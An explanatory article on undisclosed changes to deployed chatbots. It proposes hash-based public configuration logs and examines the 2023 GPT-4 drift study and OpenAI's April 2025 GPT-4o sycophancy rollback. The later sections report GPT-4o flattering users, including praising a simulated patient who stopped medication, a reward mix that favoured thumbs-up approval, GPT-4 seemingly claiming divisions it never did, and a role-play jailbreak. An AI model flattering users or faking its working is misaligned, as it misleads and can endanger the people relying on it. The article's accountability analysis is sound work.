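# Silent changes to deployed chatbots and what a configuration log would have shown

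## What makes up a chatbot's configuration, and what a log of it would record

A deployed chatbot, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude or xAI's Grok, is a service that a company runs on its own servers. Users have only an app or a web page, so the company can change whatever produces the answers at any time without sending users anything, and companies often do. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it had made the chatbot flatter its users. People usually learn of such changes when the chatbot starts to behave oddly and users compare notes. The company may explain the change later, explain only part of it, or never explain it.

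Web security engineers built public logs to address a similar problem. A configuration log for a chatbot would be a public list of changes to the service. The company could add entries, but nobody could alter or remove one unnoticed. Such a log would have helped in some of the known episodes and been useless in others, depending on what the company changed and what the log could record.

### One message through a chatbot

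When a user submits a question, software called a router decides which model or server will handle it. The harness, the program around the model, then assembles the input. It starts with the system prompt, a set of instructions from the company that users normally do not see, and adds the earlier turns of the conversation and any results from a web search or another tool. The model that processes this text consists of weights, the numbers learned in training. A snapshot is one fixed, usually dated, version of those weights. Inference settings control, for instance, how long the model may reason before it answers and how much chance enters the choice of each word. Serving code carries out the arithmetic on the company's chips. The harness may pass the answer through a safety filter before the user sees it.

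The configuration is all of this together: everything the company controls that shapes an answer. The product's name fixes surprisingly little of it.

A chatbot's weights can change while the model's name stays the same. The Chinese developer DeepSeek has offered a model called deepseek-chat since May 2024 through its API, the channel programs use to call a model. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) counts ten documented releases under that name over nineteen months. Google has also changed the model behind a name, by redirecting requests, and the model's response gives no sign of the swap. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) cites Google's changelog of 8 October 2026, under which requests for gemini-3.7-flash now go to gemini-3.8-flash.

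InfoQ (2025) reported that a routing fault at Anthropic affected 16% of requests to the model Sonnet 4 in the worst hour of 31 August 2025. In the same weeks, a wrong setting on some servers corrupted output from several Claude models, and none of the models affected by either fault changed names during this time.

The code that serves a model can affect its answers even when it has no bugs. For example, companies often store weights at reduced numerical precision to save memory, which can change the answers. Abraham and Bucknall compared two firms that host other developers' models, both of which offer OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b. Together AI states that it serves the weights in a compressed format called MXFP4, but Groq (unrelated to Grok) does not disclose the precision it uses. As Facchini reads its documentation, OpenAI acknowledges that its infrastructure settings change a few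 times a year and can alter the output of an unchanged model.

A safety filter is a separate program, so a company can replace it without changing the model. Anthropic did this on 1 July 2026, when it redeployed its model Fable 5 with a new filter and the same weights. The system prompt is even easier to change because it is only text.

Dated names partly solve this problem. Four of the six companies whose documents Facchini read offer developers names that are meant to stay fixed. Only Anthropic promises this without restriction, and its promise does not cover infrastructure, routing, safety filters or default settings. People who use the chat window get less than developers do. Abraham and Bucknall looked at seven companies that run both an API and a chatbot, and none discloses which snapshot serves the chatbot at a given time.

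The parts also differ in how much a person can learn by looking at a change. *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* (2026) bases its design for automated credit decisions on this difference. An edit to the harness appears as a line-by-line diff of a named component, and an engineer can undo it by restoring the old version. A weight update shifts a great many numbers slightly, and a list of those shifts would mean nothing to a reader. The paper also warns that an identical harness can behave differently if the provider changes the hosted model it runs on.

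### Degrees of silence

A silent change is a configuration change that the company did not tell users about when it took effect, or told them about without giving its content. Abraham and Bucknall use a narrower definition, which counts only changes that materially affect what users see. Their definition suits a disclosure rule but fits a history of episodes less well, because people often dispute whether a change mattered, and the company itself may not find out until weeks later. A log has to record each change before anyone knows whether it mattered.

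A change can be wholly or partly silent. The company may announce nothing, or it may announce the change late. *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic's public incident page for the faults just mentioned, dates the discovery of the root causes to 12 September and the full technical account to 17 September, though the trouble had started in August. Late explanation of a fault need not mean concealment, since Anthropic had to find the bugs first. A company may also announce a change without describing it. OpenAI's remark about infrastructure is a fairly clear example, since developers learn from it that something changes a few times a year, but never what or on which day. Google's redirect was not silent by this definition, because the changelog gave the date and both names, although a developer who never opened it would not have known.

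### Certificate Transparency

The model for a configuration log is the public log of web certificates. When a browser connects to a bank, the bank's server presents a certificate, a signed file in which a certification authority vouches that the server belongs to the bank. If an authority issues a certificate for the bank's address to somebody else, that person can impersonate the bank, and the bank has no way of knowing. *Certificate Transparency* (Laurie, Langley and Kasper, 2013) proposed that authorities enter every certificate in public logs, so that the bank can watch for certificates it never asked for. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, 2021) revised the protocol. Both versions state that the logs prevent nothing by themselves and that somebody has to read them.

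The Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes internet standards, generalised the idea in June 2026. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheme in which an issuer signs a statement about any product, a service records the statement, and a receipt proves that it was recorded. Certificate Transparency is one instance of this scheme, and a log of chatbot configurations could be another.

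*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) already proposes a list of fields for records that an organisation keeps on its own language models, mainly for its own reviewers and outside auditors. Each record has an identifier, a time, the system and the person or program that acted, the type of event, identifiers for the model, the dataset and the deployment, a free field for details, and hashes that link it to the neighbouring record. One event type, ServingConfigChanged, covers prompt templates, settings for generating text, tool configuration and rollbacks. Another, RolloutChanged, records which users get the new version, which would be especially important in a chatbot log because companies commonly try a change on a fraction of users first. The scheme also records who approved a change and why, which a public log might well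 leave out.

### Hashes and a log with four entries

A hash is a short fingerprint of a file. The SHA-256 function turns any file, from a single sentence to a terabyte of weights, into 32 bytes. The hash of "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" begins d7a8fbb3, and adding a full stop to the sentence changes the beginning to ef537f25. The same file always gives the same hash, nobody knows how to construct two different files that share one, and nobody can compute the file from the hash.

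That last property doesn't hold when the value is easy to guess. If a chatbot's reasoning setting can only be "low", "medium" or "high", anyone can hash the three words and see which one matches. A company that wants to hide the value has to add a long random string before hashing. Being able to check a guess is also useful. Users regularly coax system prompts out of chatbots, and a published hash of the prompt without a random string would let them check whether the text they extracted is exactly right.

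Now take an invented chatbot whose log has four entries. The hashes are invented too, and cut to four characters.

| Entry | Date | Part changed | Hash of the new value |
|---|---|---|---|
| E0 | 2 March | everything, at launch | weights 7c1e, prompt 41b0, settings 9d2f |
| E1 | 9 March | system prompt | a86c |
| E2 | 16 March | inference settings | 05e7 |
| E3 | 18 March | system prompt | 41b0 |

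Even without knowing the contents, a reader can see that the prompt changed on 9 March and that the company restored the original on 18 March, because 41b0 appears again. The reader can also see that the inference settings did not change back. If the company told the press on 18 March that it had "reverted the update", that would be true of the prompt but not of the whole configuration.

So far this is a list on a website, and the company could edit it. The protection comes from a Merkle tree, a way of combining hashes in pairs until one is left:

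```
          k
        /   \
       g     h
      / \   / \
     a   b c   d
     |   | |   |
    E0  E1 E2  E3
```

Each lowercase letter is a hash, H is the hash function, and ‖ joins two strings end to end. The hash a is H(0 ‖ E0), and b, c and d are computed from E1, E2 and E3 in the same way. One level up, g = H(1 ‖ a ‖ b) and h = H(1 ‖ c ‖ d). The root is k = H(1 ‖ g ‖ h). The leading 0 or 1 (a single byte in the real protocol) keeps anyone from passing off an inner node as an entry. Changing one comma in E0 changes a, which changes g and therefore k. The log's operator periodically signs and publishes a tree head, which contains the root, the number of entries and the time.

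An inclusion proof shows that a given entry is in the tree. For E2, it consists of two hashes, d and g. The reader computes c from E2, joins it with d to get h, joins g with h to get k, and compares k with the signed root. If they match, E2 is in the log. The proof's length grows only with the logarithm of the number of entries, so a proof for a log of a million entries contains about twenty hashes.

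A consistency proof shows that a newer log contains an older one unchanged. Suppose a reader saved the tree head of 17 March, when the log had three entries and the root was H(1 ‖ g ‖ c). The next day the root is k, and the proof consists of c, d and g. The reader recomputes the old root from g and c and checks it against the saved one. The reader then computes h from c and d, and the new root from g and h. Because both roots were computed from the same g and c, the first three entries are the same in both trees.

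Deletion fails for this reason. Say the company regrets E2, which records a cut in reasoning time, and on 1 April publishes a log that lists E0, E1, E3. The reader has saved a head that the company signed when the first three entries were E0, E1 and E2, and the first three entries of the new log hash to a different root. No consistency proof can link the old head to the new log unless the company finds another entry with the same hash as E2. The company also cannot deny issuing the old head, because its signature is on it.

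Backdating is possible because the tree does not check dates. Laurie and colleagues say in version 2.0 that entries need not be in strict chronological order. On 1 April, for example, the company could append a fifth entry and date it 10 March. But anyone who holds the tree head of 18 March has a signed statement that the log had four entries that day. The new entry is not among them, so the company must have added it later. If the company instead inserts the entry between E1 and E2, the log no longer matches the old root. An entry's position therefore shows the earliest date the company could have added it, and more frequent tree heads make that date more precise.

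All of this depends on somebody having kept an old tree head and on everybody seeing the same log. An operator could keep two logs, each consistent in itself, and show one to journalists and the other to regulators. In 2013, Laurie and colleagues were optimistic that nobody would have to trust a log blindly, because comparing tree heads would expose the trick. In version 2.0, however, they told readers to treat each log as a trusted third party, since there were not yet agreed methods for making the comparison. A company that logs its own chatbot is a poor choice for that role. Outsiders could address most of this problem by storing copies of each tree head and comparing them.

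(A Merkle tree may be more than a chatbot needs. Ojewale and colleagues use a simple chain, in which each record contains the hash of the one before, and a checker replays the chain from the start. A chatbot log with a few thousand entries is small enough to download and replay whole. The tree earns its keep if every answer is to arrive with a short proof that its configuration is in the log.)

### Three kinds of log, and what none of them can do

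A browser can check a certificate against a log because it receives the certificate itself, and the aim from 2013 onwards was for browsers to refuse any certificate without proof of logging. A chatbot user receives only text, which cannot be hashed and matched to a set of weights or a prompt. Outsiders can also submit a suspicious certificate to a log themselves, whereas nobody outside xAI can submit xAI's system prompt unless it has leaked.

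A log's usefulness therefore depends on what its entries contain and what links them to the servers. It helps to distinguish three kinds of log.

A hash-only log records times and hashes but no readable content, so companies could adopt it without revealing trade secrets. The general architecture described by Birkholz and colleagues allows a statement about a file's hash when the file itself is too large or too sensitive to submit. The hosting company Replicate already does part of this by identifying each version of a model by a hash of its content and keeping old versions available. Abraham and Bucknall found no other provider or host in their sample that did the same.

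A readable log also shows prompts and settings as text. It still records weights as hashes, partly because they are the company's main asset and partly because, as with the credit system above, nobody would learn anything from reading them.

With an enforced log, the servers will not run a configuration that has no entry. The nearest working example, Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, has a different purpose. It processes AI requests that an iPhone or Mac can't handle by itself, and Apple designed it to keep the data private. Willison (2024) quotes Apple's promise that a user's device will send data only to servers that can prove cryptographically that they run software listed in a public, append-only log. Apple also rules out loading additional software while a server runs. Otherwise, a server could start with a logged program and then fetch an unlogged one. *Verifiable Manifest Signing and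 Transparency Enforcement for Secure MCP-Based LLM Pipelines* (2026) applies a related rule to the tools that language models call. A tool's description must pass a signature check and a policy check before anything runs, and the system adds each accepted description to a Merkle tree.

No log makes a company record a change that it chooses to hide. The company writes the entries in a hash-only or readable log, so it can leave a change out. Birkholz and colleagues acknowledge that issuers in their architecture can make false statements and can refuse to register some or all of the true ones. With a signature, a false entry stays on the record under the company's name. Enforcement makes hiding a change harder but not impossible. The company could run a second set of servers outside the scheme or loosen the check, and users would notice only if something on their side did the checking, as Apple's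 devices do. Enforcement also covers only what the servers measure. If the harness fetches the system prompt from a database that the check doesn't cover, the company can change the prompt without logging it, even if the log is otherwise perfectly enforced.

*IMMACULATE* (2026) describes a cryptographic way to check whether a company answers questions with the model it committed to. The company publishes a hash of its model at deployment, which binds the company to that model without revealing anything about the model. Because the hash alone does not show which model handled a given question, the server also commits to intermediate numbers from each run. This takes about a kilobyte per token (a word or piece of a word), even for the largest open models. An auditor who looks like any other customer then sends random questions and checks the calculation behind the answers.

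### How to judge an episode

Four times matter for each episode: when the change took effect (change time), when outsiders first reported it (notice time), when its cause became public (explanation time), and when the company undid it (reversal time). A fifth, hypothetical time is the earliest moment an outsider could have read a log entry about the change. This can be later than the change itself. Certificate log operators promise to add an entry within a set delay, and up to twice that delay can pass before anyone can inspect it. An enforced log reduces this lag because the entry must exist before the configuration runs. Subtracting the fifth time from the notice time gives how much warning a log would have provided. Subtracting it from the explanation time gives how much sooner people could have known the cause, if the entry pointed to it. Both calculations assume an honest entry, which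 some episodes give reason to doubt.

The last step is to ask what a reader would have found in a hash-only, a readable and an enforced log. A small case from late 2025 is an example. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) repeatedly gave Grok 4 a prompt built on ethnonationalist pseudo-science. In October 2025, the scores from the web page ranged from 10 to 92, and two weeks later they ranged from 70 to 75. The average through the API was 24.8 both times. The paper infers a silent change to the web version, which puts the change time somewhere in those two weeks. Notice came by 7 November, when Elon Musk, xAI's owner, reposted a message that cited company insiders on an update to Grok's system prompts. xAI published no documentation, so there is no official explanation time.

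A hash-only log would have recorded the date and, if the insiders were right, a new hash for the web version's system prompt and an unchanged one for the API's, which would have shown where to look. A readable log would have been needed to see the wording and get any idea of why the scores rose. Enforcement would have added some assurance that no unlogged prompt was also in use. If the cause was something other than the prompt (the web page and the API may not have run the same snapshot), a hash-only log would still have been enough to correct the rumour.

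The Grok case combines several uses of a log that are better considered separately. One is detecting that something changed. Outside measurement can do this, but with difficulty. Facchini had models decide how much to invest in startups whose founders differed only in name and university. Over five weeks, under identical sampling settings, the extra money that Claude Fable 5.1 gave to graduates of elite universities rose from 0.71 to 0.88 standard deviations. That looks like a change, but OpenAI's gpt-5.6-sol drifted from 0.27 to 0.42 within a single run, about as much as it moved over the five weeks, which Facchini attributes to instability. A log entry would not have this kind of noise, though it would not show whether the recorded change affected the answers.

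A log can also show which part of the configuration changed, which is often more useful than showing that something changed, since users tend to blame the model for whatever goes wrong. Facchini found no document that records whether anything about Claude's serving changed in those five weeks. A log with one line per part would show whether it had, though a change that coincides with a shift in behaviour may not have caused it. Ojewale and colleagues make the same reservation about their audit trails, which establish the order of events but leave the causes to judgement.

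The remaining use of a log is to prove that the company restored something or never changed it. Restoration is easier to prove, as the repeated 41b0 showed, and hashes are enough if the log is honest. Proving that something never changed is harder because the proof depends on the absence of an entry. In a hash-only or readable log, readers have only the company's word that no entry means no change, and only enforcement provides independent evidence. The proof also applies only to the parts that the log covers. A log of weights alone would have shown no change to Fable 5 on 1 July 2026, the day its safety filter changed.

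## New weights under the same name: the 2023 measurements of GPT-4

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and updated both it and the older GPT-3.5 in June. ChatGPT ran on both models. Developers could also call them through OpenAI's API, either by an undated name such as gpt-4, which OpenAI could point at new weights, or by a dated name such as gpt-4-0314, which referred to the March snapshot. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) asked the March and June snapshots of each model the same questions and got very different answers.

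Confino (2023) reported in the Fortune article *Over just a few months, ChatGPT went from correctly answering a simple math problem...* that the chatbot's score at identifying prime numbers had dropped from 98% to 2%. A later version of the study it covered gives 84% and 51%, and comparing the two pairs of figures helps to show what the new weights changed.

### The tests and their results

Chen and colleagues called the snapshots through the API and left the system prompt at its default. They set the temperature, the setting for chance in word choice, to 0.1, so that answers would vary little between runs. The first version of the study covered four tasks and the revised version eight. For five of them, Chen and colleagues report these results:

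| Task | Questions | GPT-4, March to June | GPT-3.5, March to June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prime or composite: correct | 1,000 | 84.0% to 51.1% | 49.6% to 76.2% |
| Counting "happy" numbers: correct | 500 | 83.6% to 35.2% | 30.6% to 48.2% |
| Sensitive questions: answered | 100 | 21% to 5% | 2% to 8% |
| Opinion survey: answered | 1,506 | 97.6% to 22.1% | up 2 points |
| Code: accepted as delivered | 50 | 52% to 10% | 22% to 2% |

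Results on the other three tasks were mixed. GPT-4 improved from 1.2% to 37.8% on questions that require several Wikipedia passages, while GPT-3.5 lost almost nine points. The software for this test expected replies in a fixed format, so the March GPT-4 could be marked wrong for a correct answer in the wrong format. On a US medical exam, GPT-4 fell from 86.6% to 82.4%, but 12.2% of its answers changed, so the June version must have corrected some old mistakes while making new ones. Both models gained about two points on visual puzzles.

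Chance cannot explain differences of this size. GPT-3.5 changed 27% of its survey answers between March and June. When asked twice, the March version changed only 2.8% of its answers and the June version 7.0%. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) calls these two figures the closest published counterpart to its own null test. That test measures how much the results move when the model has not changed, and many drift studies omit such a check.

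### Why the prime numbers give two results

The first version of the study tested GPT-4 on 500 numbers, all of them prime. GPT-4 labelled 488 (97.6%) correctly in March and 12 (2.4%) in June. Within days, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) noted in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that the test was flawed because a program that always answers "prime" would score 100%.

A program that answers "prime" 97.6% of the time, whatever the number, would score 97.6% on 500 primes, and one that does so 2.4% of the time would score 2.4%. These are exactly the published results. On a test that also included 500 composites, the first program would get 488 primes and 12 composites right, and the second would get 12 primes and 488 composites right. Both would score 500 out of 1,000, the score expected from coin flips, so the apparent collapse is only a change in the default answer.

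Chen and colleagues' revised test added 500 composite numbers, drawn at random from those between 1,000 and 20,000. GPT-4 scored 840 out of 1,000 on it in March and 511 in June. If its answers on the primes are the same as in the first version, subtracting the correct ones from these scores gives the number of composites it got right.

| | Primes right, of 500 | Composites right, of 500 | Score on primes only | Score on both |
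|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program that nearly always answers "prime" | 488 | 12 | 97.6% | 50.0% |
| Program that nearly always answers "composite" | 12 | 488 | 2.4% | 50.0% |
| GPT-4, March | 488 | 352 | 97.6% | 84.0% |
| GPT-4, June | 12 | 499 | 2.4% | 51.1% |
| Rule that looks only at the last digit | 500 | about 337 | 100% | 83.7% |

The June model matches the second program almost exactly. The study's own breakdown for June agrees with the subtraction: 49.9% of all the questions were composites labelled correctly, and 48.8% were primes labelled as composites. (The paper adds these up to 99.7%, but they make 98.7%.)

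The March model did much better than the first program, since it recognised 352 composites. This is weak evidence of real ability, because most composites are easy to recognise. About 67% of those in this range end in an even digit or a 5. Labelling those numbers composite and all others prime would score about 83.7% on the revised test, and GPT-4 scored 84.0%.

This near match doesn't prove that the model used such a rule, but the published responses suggest that easy cases accounted for many of its correct answers. GPT-4 correctly rejected 16450 as even and 9175 as divisible by 5. For 4323, it wrote that division by 3 gives 1441 "with a remainder", although 3 × 1441 is exactly 4323. It made the same mistake with 11 and concluded that the number was prime.

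Narayanan and Kapoor had ruled out the shortcut in their own test by using 500 products of two primes and discarding any number with a factor below 30. On these numbers, the March GPT-4 almost always answered "prime" and the June GPT-4 almost always answered "composite". GPT-3.5 changed in the opposite direction. Narayanan and Kapoor judged all four snapshots equally bad at the task.

They also argued that the model mostly pretended to do the work. For 19997, it listed the primes to try and then said that none of them divided the number, without doing any division. They would have accepted a printed remainder for each division as clear evidence of reasoning. Parts of the appendix to the revised study come close to that. For 3529, the March model went through the odd primes up to 59 and gave a quotient for each. Chen and colleagues also checked eight responses by hand and found the logic mostly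 sound and seven conclusions correct. So GPT-4 seems to have done the divisions in some runs and skipped them in others, and the 84% figure cannot show how often it did each.

### Step-by-step prompting, formatting and refusals

Chen and colleagues offer a different explanation for the drop, which is that the June GPT-4 stopped following their instruction to think step by step. This instruction is a standard way to get better answers on problems that need reasoning. The March version followed it and wrote 638 characters on average for each prime-number question. The June version averaged 3.9 characters, room for only a bare "[No]". The instruction raised accuracy from 59.6% to 84.0% in March but made practically no difference in June (51.0% without it, 51.1% with it). Narayanan and Kapoor also found that the steps were missing, but they did not think this made the prime-number test sound.

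The happy-number task is better evidence, and it was not among the four tasks that Narayanan and Kapoor criticised. A number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of the squares of its digits eventually gives 1. For example, 13 gives 1 + 9 = 10, and 10 gives 1. The model had to count the happy numbers in a short interval, so no default answer would do well on every question. In March, the instruction to think step by step raised GPT-4's score from 27.0% to 83.6%, which is far too high for guessing, so the working was plainly useful. The June version left out the working even though the prompt asked for it, nearly always answered 0 or 1, and was right about a third of the time.

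The code result has a simpler cause, a change in formatting. The test used 50 easy problems from LeetCode, a programming-exercise site, and sent each response straight to the site's automatic judge. The judge accepted 26 of GPT-4's programs in March and 5 in June. But the June version had started to put triple quotation marks around its code, probably so that a chat window would display it neatly, and the judge cannot run a file that contains them. After Chen and colleagues removed everything that was not code, 35 of the June programs passed, while the March score stayed at 26 because that version had added nothing. The extra text had therefore caused 30 failures, and the June programs were better than the March ones. The change would still have broken software that passed the output directly to a Python interpreter, and the prompt had asked for the code only.

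The fall in answers to sensitive questions was closer to what OpenAI presumably wanted. Chen and colleagues wrote 100 questions that a chatbot should not answer directly and labelled the responses by hand. GPT-4 answered 21 in March and 5 in June, and its refusals became shorter and gave fewer reasons. The researchers also put each question inside a popular jailbreak, a prompt that asks the model to play an amoral character. With the jailbreak, GPT-4 directly answered 78% of the questions in March and 31% in June. It also answered fewer questions in the opinion survey, but that change is harder to call an improvement, since the June version declined more than three quarters of ordinary polling questions, in one case on the ground that it had no personal opinions.

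Chen and colleagues suggest that these findings are connected because GPT-4 had become worse at following instructions in general, and they wrote extra tests to check this. When they asked for a yes or no in square brackets, GPT-4 complied 99.5% of the time in March and 0.5% in June. This drop overstates the change, because the June model did use the brackets but capitalised the first letter of the answer, which the scoring treated as a failure, as the judge had done with the quotation marks. The results are harder to dismiss when they asked it not to apologise or describe itself as an AI model, where compliance fell from 74% to 19%. Some failures appeared only when GPT-4 had to combine instructions. It removed quotation marks or added commas about as well as before when asked for only one of these, but scored 24 points lower when asked for both. The explanation fits much of the data, but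 not GPT-3.5, which showed no consistent trend in following instructions.

### Capability and behaviour

Narayanan and Kapoor's main objection is that the study does not show a loss of capability. They use "capability" to mean something a model can do, and "behaviour" to mean what it does in response to a particular prompt. Models acquire capabilities mostly in pre-training, which takes months for the largest ones and which companies do not repeat. Companies do regularly fine-tune their models, and this cheaper round of training shapes how a model responds and can bring out or suppress a capability. One would therefore expect an updated model to keep its capabilities and change its behaviour, and Narayanan and Kapoor found nothing in the study that contradicts this. Kapoor later speculated, in Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, that fine-tuning after March had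 included fewer primes and more composites, and so changed the default answer from yes to no.

The distinction matters because many users believed that OpenAI had deliberately made GPT-4 worse to save computing costs, and they took the study as proof. OpenAI denied the accusation. Narayanan and Kapoor reported that Zaharia had confirmed the study made no such claim. Zou told Scientific American that it was "very difficult to say" whether either model was getting better or worse in general.

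The revised study answers part of the criticism. It adds composite numbers, happy numbers and scores for cleaned-up code, and it cites Narayanan and Kapoor for reporting similar findings about default answers. It still concludes that the models got substantially worse at some tasks. One commenter on AI Snake Oil (2023), the newsletter that published the critique, cited the 1,000 questions and the code tests as evidence that Narayanan and Kapoor had misread the paper, apparently without realising that the critique was of an earlier version. The revised figures also appear in Chen, Zaharia and Zou's workshop paper, *Analyzing ChatGPT's Behavior Shifts Over Time*. Price (2024), in *Journal Article*, noted the study's publication in the *Harvard Data Science Review*.

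Another commenter asked why users should care about the distinction between capability and behaviour, since they pay for outputs and cannot observe a capability that the model does not display. Narayanan and Kapoor had largely accepted this point, writing that a change in behaviour can harm a user about as much as a lost capability, because prompts and software that took a long time to get right may stop working. But a developer can respond to a change in behaviour by stripping quotation marks or finding a prompt that brings the reasoning back, and neither would help if the ability were gone. The June GPT-4 did much worse on the happy numbers test with the same prompt, but nobody showed that it would have failed with a better one, so a loss of capability remains unproven.

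### What a log would have added

OpenAI announced this change two weeks in advance in *Function calling and other API updates* (2023), a post of 13 June. The post introduced gpt-4-0613 and said that requests for plain gpt-4 would go to it from 27 June. Developers who needed more time could request gpt-4-0314 by name. The change was therefore not silent in the API, and a log entry on 27 June would have come after the announcement. The study depended on OpenAI offering both snapshots at the same time, so anyone able to repeat it already knew that the weights differed.

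The post described new features and gave no hint of shorter answers or quotation marks around code. On 20 July, after the study had made news, OpenAI added that most of its measurements had improved but that performance on some tasks might have got worse. Willison (2023) suggested that the lack of release notes might be the biggest story. His criticism is fair about the effects, but less fair about the date and the names, which OpenAI had published.

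A log could still have given API users some details that the post left out. Chen and colleagues guessed that OpenAI had deployed a stronger safety layer in June, because GPT-4 refused more often. If the log had listed the weights and the safety filter separately, users could have checked whether the filter changed that day. If the filter had not changed, any new caution must have come from somewhere else, most likely the weights.

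The log would have been more useful later, to people trying to establish which snapshot an undated name had pointed to on a particular day. Abraham and Bucknall found that all nine companies in their sample offer versioned names, but found only two that publish a central list of which snapshot each undated name currently stands for. Researchers often use undated names anyway. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026) examined 40 research records and found a dated snapshot or something equally precise in seven. *From Mutation to Medication* (2026), a study of medical advice from language models, used undated names and reports that nobody can now recover which snapshots answered. A hash-only log would be enough to fill this gap if it recorded which hash each name pointed to.

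A case from 2025 shows how a missing record can leave a change in behaviour unexplained. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) tested ChatGPT-5 through the API in early October and compared the results with another group's from mid-August. In August the model had shown roughly ten times as much harmful behaviour as helpful behaviour in long conversations, and in October the ratio was reversed. ChatGPT-4o scored about the same both times, which makes a difference in the test procedure a less likely cause. The most obvious explanation is new weights under the same name, which a log entry could have confirmed or ruled out.

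People who used the ChatGPT app in 2023 had less information than developers did. Chen and colleagues never tested the app, although headlines implied they had, and OpenAI's post gave no date for putting the new weights in the app. *ChatLog* (2023), a project that tracked ChatGPT's scores month by month, had to infer updates from sudden changes in those scores. ChatGPT's reading comprehension score fell from 58% in March to 48% in April, and its emotion recognition score rose from 25% in June to 29% in July, so *ChatLog* concluded that OpenAI had probably updated the chatbot in March and June but not in between.

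That interval matters because, according to Narayanan and Kapoor, users had been complaining since about May. OpenAI called the June release the first update to these models, so the early complaints can hardly have been about new weights in the API. They could have been about some other change to the app, or about no change at all. Willison thought it more likely that people were noticing more of the flaws as the novelty wore off. An honest hash-only log of the app would have shown the dates of any changes in May. If it used the same hashes as the API, users could also have worked out whether the study applied to them. The same uncertainty returned in late 2023, when users complained that GPT-4 had become lazy.

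In July 2023 OpenAI promised developers that it would not change a pinned model, one with a dated name, in ways that affect its outputs. Facchini ran the startup-investment test on the snapshot gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 in September 2025 and again a year later with identical prompts, and the overall pattern of bias had changed (p = 0.005). For example, the model gave founders with French names 0.30 standard deviations more money than founders with White American names in the first run, but the difference was zero in the second. The evidence is moderate, because no single difference remains significant after the strictest correction for multiple comparisons, and Facchini did not save the model name that the API returned in the first run. Facchini cannot tell whether OpenAI changed how it served the model or replaced the weights. A log with separate hashes for the weights and the serving code would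 help to settle this, if OpenAI kept it honestly.

*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) found something similar in a Claude model whose weights and configuration Anthropic promises not to update. Between June and August, one component of the bias halved while a related one did not change. The paper attributes this to a change in when the model reasons before it answers, which a log of weights would not have shown.

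Nobody could have used a hash of the weights to predict the effects that Chen and colleagues measured. Changing a single weight would have altered the hash as completely as the whole June update did, so a new hash doesn't indicate how large a change is or whether it makes the model better or worse. Under the same new hash, GPT-4 got worse at counting happy numbers and better at answering questions from Wikipedia. Its code score fell from 26 to 5 if the quotation marks were left in, but rose from 26 to 35 if they were removed. A readable log would have had the same limitation, because it also records weights as hashes. Even OpenAI, which had the weights and its own tests, could say only that some tasks might have got worse.

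A new hash can only signal to developers that it is time to test again. In June 2023 the announcement gave them that signal, and a developer who ran a few coding prompts through gpt-4-0613 before 27 June would have seen the quotation marks at once. Make's *OpenAI model deprecations on March 26, 2026* gives that date for the end of gpt-4-0314, and OpenAI's *Deprecation notice* set the shutdown of gpt-4-0613 for 23 October 2026, so outsiders can no longer rerun the 2023 comparison. Make, which sells office automation software, sends requests for the March snapshot to GPT-4.1 and warns its customers that their menus may still show the old name.

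## The GPT-4o sycophancy update of April 2025

When OpenAI replaced GPT-4's weights in June 2023, it gave developers two weeks' notice and let them keep using the old version by name. When it replaced GPT-4o's weights in April 2025, users of the ChatGPT app got no advance notice and could not keep using the old version. OpenAI also edited the system prompt, then withdrew the new version because it flattered users. Outsiders read both versions of the prompt but could not inspect the weights, and for several days many of them blamed the prompt for the flattery.

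### From rollout to rollback

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company started the rollout on Thursday 24 April and completed it on Friday 25 April. It monitored usage and feedback over the next two days and by Sunday had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it edited the system prompt as a quick remedy. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o. The rollback took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable. The company published a short explanation on 29 April and the full one on 2 May.

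Users complained straight away, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025). One user asked mockingly whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. VentureBeat (2025) printed a more serious exchange, in which a commentary account posed as someone who had stopped taking medication and left their family over radio signals coming through the walls. ChatGPT congratulated the supposed patient on taking control of their life. OpenAI later acknowledged that, besides flattering users, the update had validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

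Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, soon agreed with the complaints. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) quoted him on 26 April as saying that the model "glazes too much", or flatters too much. Late on Sunday he wrote that the last couple of updates had made its personality too sycophantic. The notice time was therefore 25 or 26 April, at most two days after the change time.

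### Training on thumbs-up clicks

OpenAI makes an update like this one by training an existing base model further. It first fine-tunes the model on good answers written by people or other models. It then uses reinforcement learning, which scores the model's answers with several reward signals and makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals include correctness, safety and whether users like the answer, and OpenAI sets the weight of each.

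The April update combined several changes, including some meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One of them added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A hypothetical example shows how this can happen. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 on the thumbs signal, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If only the primary signal counts, the honest answer scores higher and training makes honesty more likely. If the primary signal counts for 60% of the total and the thumbs signal for 40%, the honest answer scores 0.68 and the flattering one 0.72, so training makes flattery more likely even though the primary signal hasn't changed.

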